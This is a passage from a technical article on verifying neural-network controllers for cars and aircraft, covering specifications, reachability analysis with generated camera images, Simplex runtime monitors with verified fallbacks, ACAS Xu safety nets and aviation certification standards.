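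Robustness is also the wrong requirement near some inputs. The correct answer changes at x = 50, so a network that gave the same answer for all x from 48 to 52 would be wrong for some of them.

### A reference to match

Some networks imitate an existing design, which can then serve as the specification. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, replace a table of scores that takes up more than 2 gigabytes with about 2.3 megabytes of weights. Given a rule for interpolating between table entries, a verifier can try to prove that every network score stays within some distance ε of the table's score.

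The network's advice may still differ from the table's, because the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Suppose the table gives 10.0 for a weak left turn and 10.3 for a strong one, and ε is 0.2. The network may compute 10.2 and 10.1, and so advise the strong turn. The two are certain to agree only where the lowest score in the table is more than 2ε = 0.4 below the next lowest.

The table may also be wrong, because an optimisation program computed it from assumptions about how aircraft move and from penalties that people chose. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved a theorem about when vertical advice is safe. They compared the theorem with the advice given by a version of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, and found that the two conflicted in some encounters. A network that matched such a table exactly would give the same wrong advice.

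### Specifications from the network's own activations

In 2023 Chuqin Geng and colleagues proposed deriving the specification from the network itself. They record which ReLUs are active and which are inactive on nearly all training images of a class. A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns every input with this pattern to that class.

In the braking network, the example x = 80 makes a active and leaves b inactive, while x = 20 leaves both inactive. A verifier can prove two statements:

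- if a is active and b is not, which means 70 < x ≤ 90, the car brakes;
- if both are inactive, which means x ≤ 70, the car doesn't brake.

Together these cover 90 of the 100 units, compared with 8 for local robustness. Geng and colleagues report a similar advantage on images of handwritten digits, where the patterns they could verify covered 84% of the data.

The obvious objection is that the method is circular, because a mistake that the network makes consistently becomes part of its own specification. The statement about x ≤ 70 is true of the network, but it includes the pedestrians between 50 and 70 pixels tall for whom the car should brake. One could reply that if thousands of correctly labelled images share a pattern, other images with that pattern probably belong to the same class. This statistical argument is reasonable, but it depends on the labelled images, and the proof adds nothing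 to it.

### Specifying the vehicle

The requirement that a car must stop before it hits anyone can be written in terms of positions and speeds, without mentioning pixels. In a 2022 article in Communications of the ACM, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system in this way, without trying to define the correct output of a perception network. A perception error then matters only if it causes the system to violate its specification. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian 200 m away but detects them at 100 m, the car can still stop in time.

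The verifier now needs a model of the car, the other road users and the camera. Assumptions about people can alone decide whether verification succeeds. A car that can decelerate at 7.93 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 7.93) ≈ 6.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 m ahead, no controller can meet the requirement. But if it excludes this, the proof doesn't apply to a street where it happens. Developers may also leave something important out of the model because they never thought of it.

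The camera is the hardest part to model. Researchers have either replaced it with a network that generates images or assumed a limit on how wrong the perception network can be.

### A generated runway

Sydney Katz and colleagues (not Guy Katz, who tested the ACAS Xu networks) studied a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s. The network estimates p, the distance from the centreline, and θ, the heading error, from an 8 × 16 greyscale image taken by a camera on the wing. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

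They used 10,000 images from a flight simulator to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from the training images. The generator receives p, θ and two extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. When the generator's output is fed to the steering network, the two form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

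Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. For an aircraft starting within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, the computed set of possible positions and headings shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 s and stayed there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards. These aircraft probably have too little time to turn.

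The proof covers every image that the generator can produce when the two extra numbers lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The original range was −1 to 1, but the generator produced faulty images near the ends of that range. To find what the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. This test revealed that an alternative generator had learned to produce only the gaps between dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images containing a dash.

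However, the training images all come from one 200 m stretch of a simulated runway, so the test can't detect anything that is missing from both the images and the generator. For the proof to apply to a real aircraft, every image the camera could take in a given state would have to produce a steering angle within the range computed for that state. Nobody can prove this without first defining the set of real images.

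### A generated road

Cai and colleagues used the same method for a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells. When they analysed one tick at a time, they couldn't prove any cell safe, not even the one for a car 60 m away that is barely moving. Such a car moves at most 0.3 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.015 m per tick, but the analysis rounds its new position outwards to whole cells, which are 0.6 m long. The enclosure therefore moves one cell closer on every tick and reaches the stationary vehicle after about 5 s.

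Analysing three ticks together produced proofs for 2,669 cells but left 38.7% of the grid unresolved. With a controller that ran 5 times a second instead of 20, only 3.5% remained unresolved, although the car then failed from slightly more starting points. The slower controller was easier to verify because the errors accumulated over fewer ticks.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the remaining cells, partly by working backwards from the collision states. They also verified most of a colour version, with a different image generator that they call a world model:

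| Camera model | Verification by | Safe | Fails | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the failing cells would fail under any controller. The car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs at least v² / 15.86 metres to stop. On about 31% of the grid the car is already too close to stop in time, which accounts for roughly 3,150 of the 3,464 failing cells.

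The only complete result is for the grey GAN, the less realistic of the two camera models. Akinwande and colleagues compared each model's images with the driving simulator's by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The GAN scored 0.449, because it gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. The colour world model scored 0.823. Unlike a GAN's extra inputs, the world model's also stand for physical conditions with stated ranges, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers.

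The colour result is for a simpler perception network than the original, which uses attention, the main operation in transformers. In about 10 hours on one graphics processor, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's distance estimates were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network.

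*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) simplifies the camera model further by generating exactly one image for each state. This made the computed sets of states between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN, but it leaves out changes in light and weather, which are a large part of the problem. Akinwande and colleagues allow for such changes, but they too trained and tested their world models only on simulated images, and no proof connects these models to a real camera.

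### Limits on perception error

The analysis can also leave out the images and assume only that the network's estimates are not too wrong. Suppose a taxiway has a left, a centre and a right lane. The controller moves the aircraft one lane to the right if the network reports "left", one lane to the left if it reports "right", and straight on if it reports "centre". The aircraft leaves the taxiway in only two of the nine combinations of true and reported lane, when it is in the left lane and the network reports "right", or the reverse. The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe is therefore that the network never confuses left with right.

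In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute such assumptions automatically. They analyse the controller and the aircraft without the camera or the network, working backwards from the bad states to find which sequences of estimates could lead to them. They prove that the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network together satisfy the resulting assumption.

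This gives the perception network a compact specification, but the specification refers to the true lane as well as to the network's output. Proving it would require showing that no image taken from the left lane makes the network output "right", which again requires a definition of the possible images. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible and suggest using the assumption for training and testing, or as the condition that a runtime monitor checks.

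Numerical limits on a network's errors can come from test data. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the errors of a taxiing network on simulated images, chose limits that covered a given fraction of them, and assumed the worst error within those limits at every moment. With limits that covered 99.68% of the errors, they verified that an aircraft starting on the centreline would stay on the runway for 20 s. With limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller could fail, though controllers with different steering constants remained safe.

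About 0.3% of the network's errors in testing fell outside the limits that the proof assumes. If the errors in 20 successive images were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the limits would be 1 − 0.9968^20 ≈ 6%. One such error might do no harm, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed an experimental taxiing system from Boeing using error rates instead of fixed limits. They replaced the camera and network with error rates from 11,108 images, then used a tool to calculate the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. The network sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes, and it mistook one class for another in 744 of 1,972 cases (37.7%).

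The calculation draws the error at each step independently, so five such mistakes in a row have a probability of only 0.377^5 ≈ 0.8%. But if a low sun causes the mistakes and stays in view, the probability could be close to 37.7%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by estimating separate error rates for each environmental condition. The rates also have to come from representative images, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that validates the guarantee in the setting where the system will operate.

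### What specification languages can express

Tools need specifications in an exact notation. The standard format in the competition for neural network verifiers is VNN-LIB. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample by combining conditions on a network's inputs and outputs with "and" and "or". For example, if the requirement is that y is at most 0.6 for all x between −1 and 1, the file describes an x in that range with y above 0.6. The verifier proves the requirement by showing that no such x exists.

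This is enough for local robustness and for limits such as the ACAS Xu properties. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the format on *vnn-list*, a mailing list for the field, in December 2025. Version 2.0 lets a single property refer to several networks, for example to require that a compressed network stays close to the original. But the variables are still the networks' inputs, outputs and internal values. A file can constrain the value of every pixel, but it can't include a condition about pedestrians unless somebody supplies a network or formula that defines what a pedestrian is. It also can't describe a car's motion unless somebody builds that motion into the network.

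Vehicle, a language from Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues, connects a property of a network to a proof about the system around it. Its compiler turns one specification into queries for a network verifier, an objective for training, and a statement that a proof assistant can use. The developers' standard example is a car on a straight road in a gusting crosswind. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre. Let p₀ and p₁ be its previous and current positions, and s₀ and s₁ the sensor's readings of them, each wrong by at most 0.25. If the network changes the car's sideways speed by y, and the wind speed changes by g, which is at most 1 in either direction, the next position is

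p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + y + g.

The specification for the network is that, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < y + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25.

A network verifier can check this. The rest of the proof is algebra. Write e₀ and e₁ for the sensor errors and d for the middle expression in the specification. Substituting y = −2s₁ + s₀ + d gives

p₂ = −2e₁ + e₀ + d + g,

so |p₂| < 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The car is therefore still on the road, its next reading is within 3.25, and the argument can be repeated for ever. If a camera replaced the position sensor, the proof would need the same limit of 0.25 on the perception network's error. Vehicle can state that assumption, but it can't prove it for all real images.

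Other notations describe behaviour over time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey their use for robots. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One of the survey's examples is an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical quantities and time limits, so the cruise-control requirement becomes

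always[0, 5 s] (gap − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0).

Each formula is only as precise as its basic statements. Someone has to define in which states of the world "the conference room is busy" is true, and if the robot judges this from a camera image, the definition is again a perception network.

### Large robot policies

A robot policy is a controller that turns a robot's observations into actions. Large ones combine vision and language. OpenVLA, released in 2024, takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and produces movements of a robot arm. A short temporal formula for this task can require that the mug is eventually in the sink and that the arm never hits anyone. But the formula doesn't define a mug, and it leaves out much of what the user wants, such as not breaking the glasses already there.

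Even with a perfect specification, OpenVLA would be too large for the methods described here. It has 7 billion weights, about 4,000 times as many as the attention network in the braking study, which has 1.73 million. With that smaller network, Akinwande and colleagues took 9.67 hours to cover 10 cells of their grid. At that rate, covering all 10,000 cells would take more than a year on one graphics processor. The state in that study also has only two variables, distance and speed, whereas a robot arm in a kitchen would need variables for its several joints and for the many objects that can move.

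Manganaris and colleagues note that the growing complexity that made learned policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them. Engineers can still prove that limits hold when ordinary software around the network enforces them, as with the earlier 30° rudder limit.

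## Verifying a monitor and a fallback instead of the network

A limiter can keep a rudder command within 30° whatever network computes it, but a fixed limit is often not enough, because whether a command is safe depends on the state of the machine. Full throttle is safe on an empty road but not 10 m behind a lorry. The *Simplex architecture* adds a small program called a **runtime monitor**, which checks each command against the current state and switches to a simpler controller when necessary. Engineers verify the monitor and the simpler controller instead of the network.

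Lui Sha described this architecture in a 2001 article. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the article, Sha's main claim is that reliability depends less on building several different versions of a system than on having one simple, reliable core. In Sha's example, a fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified bubble sort sorts the list instead. The combination is correct whatever the untrusted program does.

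A controller's commands need to be checked earlier than a sorting program's output, because nobody can undo a command once a car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

### The switching condition

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule in terms of a set R of *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Let x be the current state, u the network's proposed command, b(x) the fallback's command, and f(x, u) the next state. The set R must satisfy two conditions:

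- R contains no bad states;
- if x is in R, then f(x, b(x)) is in R.

At each clock tick, the monitor accepts the command u if f(x, u) is in R and otherwise uses the fallback b(x). If the system starts in R, it stays there forever, because every accepted command leads to a state in R and the fallback never takes the system out of R.

R is therefore an inductive invariant of the whole loop, and the proof doesn't depend on how the network computes u. For a machine that moves continuously, the monitor must also check the states between ticks.

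### A car that must stop

Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle and moving at v metres per second. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car within v²/10 metres, so R contains the states with d ≥ v²/10. To check that braking never leaves R, suppose the car brakes for t seconds. It covers vt − 2.5t² metres, and its stopping distance shrinks by

(v² − (v − 5t)²) / 10 = vt − 2.5t².

The two amounts are equal, so the margin d − v²/10 stays constant until the car stops. This completes the proof for the fallback.

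At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 m. If the monitor decides every 0.5 s and the network holds the speed constant, the car covers another 10 m before the next decision. The monitor can therefore leave the network in control only if d is at least 50 m. If a decision comes at 50 m, the fallback takes over at the next one, at 40 m, and the car stops with no distance left. If a decision comes at 49 m, the fallback takes over immediately and the car stops with 9 m left.

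The monitor's distance limit must be larger if the network can accelerate the car. At 2 m/s², the car would cover 10.25 m in half a second and reach 21 m/s, from which it would need 44.1 m to stop. The limit becomes 54.35 m.

For the constant-speed case, the monitor takes one line of code:

```
if d - 0.5*v < v*v/10 then command = brake
```

An analyser can easily prove that this line has no runtime errors. Whether it is correct as a safety rule depends on the brakes and on the measurements of d and v.

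### Taking over too soon

The network may already be braking when the monitor takes over. Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the network proposes to brake at 4 m/s². After half a second, the car would be 35.5 m away at 18 m/s, with a stopping distance of 32.4 m, so the command is safe. The one-line monitor still rejects the command because it assumes constant speed.

This unnecessary takeover is the runtime counterpart of a false alarm, and a more precise monitor can likewise avoid it. A monitor that predicts the effect of the actual command would accept the network's braking. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes short-term reachable sets for its own vehicle and for others while driving, and switches to the fallback if its own vehicle's set meets an obstacle or another vehicle's set. The added precision takes more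 computing time on the vehicle, and engineers must also verify the reachability code.

An engineer spends some time on a false alarm from Astrée before the aircraft flies, whereas an unnecessary takeover by the fallback happens in traffic, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the network, and it retrains the network on the commands that caused the takeover.

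Returning control to the network too soon can make the car alternate between the network and the fallback. If the one-line monitor starts braking at 49 m, the car is 39.6 m away at 17.5 m/s half a second later. That is just outside the limit for the new speed, so the monitor returns control to the network, then takes it back at the next decision. The car remains safe, but the ride would be unpleasant.

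### What the monitor needs

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop. If it starts braking 40 m away, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. If the reading of d may be 2 m too high and the reading of v 0.5 m/s too low, the monitor must allow for a true speed of 20.5 m/s, and the limit rises from 50 m to about 54.3 m. An undetected obstacle is much worse, because nothing then triggers the switch to the fallback. If only a camera network can detect pedestrians, the monitor depends on the same kind of component it was meant to guard against, and nobody can write down what that component should do.

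One partial remedy comes from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all their signals fit a single position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this check to a network that locates features of a runway in camera images. If the network badly misplaces one feature, that feature won't fit the position implied by the others. But mutually consistent errors can pass the check, for example if the network locates every feature on a parallel runway instead of the intended one.

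A suitable fallback must also exist. Stopping usually works for a car, but an aircraft in flight needs another option. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes.

If nobody can verify a fallback in advance, the monitor can check an escape plan at each control step. It accepts the network's command only if a plan starting from the state the command would lead to passes the check. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that these runtime checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes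 give unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions.

The guarantee covers only the requirement built into the monitor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into high-level driving commands and found that monitoring the vehicle's physical safety was not enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from everything and still take the wrong exit.

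### ACAS Xu with a safety net

For ACAS Xu, the original table of advice can serve as the fallback. The full table takes up too much memory, but the controller needs only the parts where the network's advice might differ from the table's. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed a hybrid controller on this principle in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*.

They divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network gives only advice that the table also gives somewhere in that box. If the proof failed, they stored the box and its table entries in a *safety net*. During flight, a check module determines whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the controller uses the table's advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

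An incomplete verifier does little harm here. If it fails to verify a box where the network is correct, the controller stores 24 bytes for the corners of the box, plus the table entries, and still gives the right advice. Damour and colleagues ran DeepPoly, a fast tool based on over-approximation, for about 15 minutes, then ran exact solvers on the remaining boxes for 48 to 63 hours.

The analysis covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and at the same altitude. Allowing the speeds to vary would increase this to about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same rate, the exact solvers alone would need more than 600 years on one machine, though engineers could divide the work among many machines.

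*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of the network in this design agreed with the table 95.4% of the time and needed a safety net of only 162 kB. The paper gives the size of the networks as 122 MB, which seems too high, since the original ACAS Xu networks take up about 2.3 MB and Pagetti (2023), one of the hybrid controller's designers, gives 3 MB.

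Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. Instead of proving a property of each box, they ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the points where the advice was wrong:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
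| Points with correct advice | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined controller matches the table at every grid point, however bad the networks are. A worse network only requires a larger safety net. But real encounters fall between grid points, and this controller rounds them to the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolate between table entries. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for the full circle, about one every 9°, so the rounding is considerable.

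The memory saving is also doubtful for these small systems. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the much larger ACAS Xu table. But the controller uses only the best advice at each grid point, and a plain array with one byte per point would store that in 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, less than the corresponding hybrid in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, and they present their work as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of the size of a certified system.

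Both designs also reproduce any unsafe advice in the table.

### Taxiing and flight tests

No complete table of correct answers exists for a network that steers an aircraft by camera. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a Collins Aerospace design for such a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Three conventional programs estimate the same distance independently:

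- one integrates the velocity from GPS;
- one looks for the centreline in the image with ordinary edge detection;
- one integrates acceleration from the inertial sensors, starting from the best earlier estimate.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a second component then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. SLOW avoids many unnecessary stops on the runway, because halving the speed quarters the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A tool generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that they are correct.

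To demonstrate the monitor, the developers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The network steered badly, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show that the mechanism works but give no failure rates.

The monitor enforces only the requirement to stay on the runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing also wanted its taxiing network to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. An aircraft could be outside that limit for a whole journey without the monitor halting it. Cofer also asks whether developers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because the runway's position is known and GPS can measure the aircraft's position, but a monitor that had to check for pedestrians could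 not get their positions from a map.

Collins later applied the design to a Boeing network that plans routes around other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the system predicts the flight path from the network's plan and from a conventional planner's, then chooses between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Engineers also used a verifier to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They proved that it always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but found that it doesn't always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

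NASA has tested a similar arrangement on unmanned aircraft, with safety functions that run independently of the unverified autopilot, according to Ancel (2024).

The most demanding flight results come from *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a monitor called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The monitor kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

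Guardrails has no stored list of recoverable states. It predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began immediately. Let φ(t) be the predicted state after t seconds of the manoeuvre. The function h is at least zero when the aircraft is within its limits, and h_b is at least zero in a small set of states, also within the limits, that the manoeuvre never leaves. The current state is recoverable if

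min( h_b(φ(T)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(φ(t)) ) ≥ 0.

The manoeuvre must therefore stay within the limits for T seconds and end in a state from which the system can stay within them for ever. For the braking car, the predicted path must never reach the obstacle and must end with the car stopped. As the aircraft nears the edge of the recoverable set, Guardrails gradually mixes the backup commands into the pilot's to avoid a sudden takeover.

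The flights tested Guardrails with a human pilot, not a network. The safety argument doesn't depend on what gives the commands, so it should also apply to a network, provided the model of the aircraft is accurate enough. A network might command manoeuvres that a pilot would not attempt, where the model is less accurate.

### What aviation authorities accept

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. Code coverage reveals little, because a single test can exercise almost every line of a typical network's code. The standard also calls for tracing code back to requirements, but no weight corresponds to a requirement. Cofer concludes that these checks can't reveal unintended behaviour in a network.

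EASA's concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA expects developers to give numerical bounds on how well a network generalises beyond its training data, verify it against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably across all its intended operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues report that a proposed third issue, which extends the scope to AI in general, was still open for consultation when they wrote in 2026. EASA has also begun formal rulemaking and made its first proposal in November 2025.

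A proof is one way to supply this evidence. In April 2023, EASA and Collins published a report called "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance" (ForMuLA). According to Cofer, it proposes formal methods as an expected way to meet several key objectives. Its example is estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component, a task that Collins also contributed to the verification competition.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets EASA's requirement for bounds on generalisation without statistical estimates, because checking every grid point leaves no unseen inputs. This is their reading of the objectives, not a decision by EASA, and it depends on treating the grid as the complete set of inputs.

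SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for American and European aviation, are also jointly developing an industry standard under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. Christensen and colleagues call it forthcoming and use its earlier number, AS6983. In the process Cofer outlined in 2023, developers must show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour, and then that the version installed in the aircraft preserves the network's properties. Proofs about the network can contribute to both steps.

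ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, takes the Simplex approach. It describes how to use runtime monitors to limit the behaviour of a "complex function", such as a network. Proof is useful here mainly for the monitor and the switching logic. Cofer describes the goal as persuading the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture once, so that developers can later change the network without recertifying the aircraft.

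How much evidence a network needs depends on the harm it could do. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted selected learned components, such as a classifier for runway signs, into existing processes up to level C, the middle of DO-178C's five levels. Cofer proposes starting with two groups of networks. The first is networks whose failure would have only minor effects, for which black-box tests would be the main evidence. The second is networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which could qualify even for level A if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. In 2023 he judged that complex networks, such as image-processing networks, could not yet meet that requirement.
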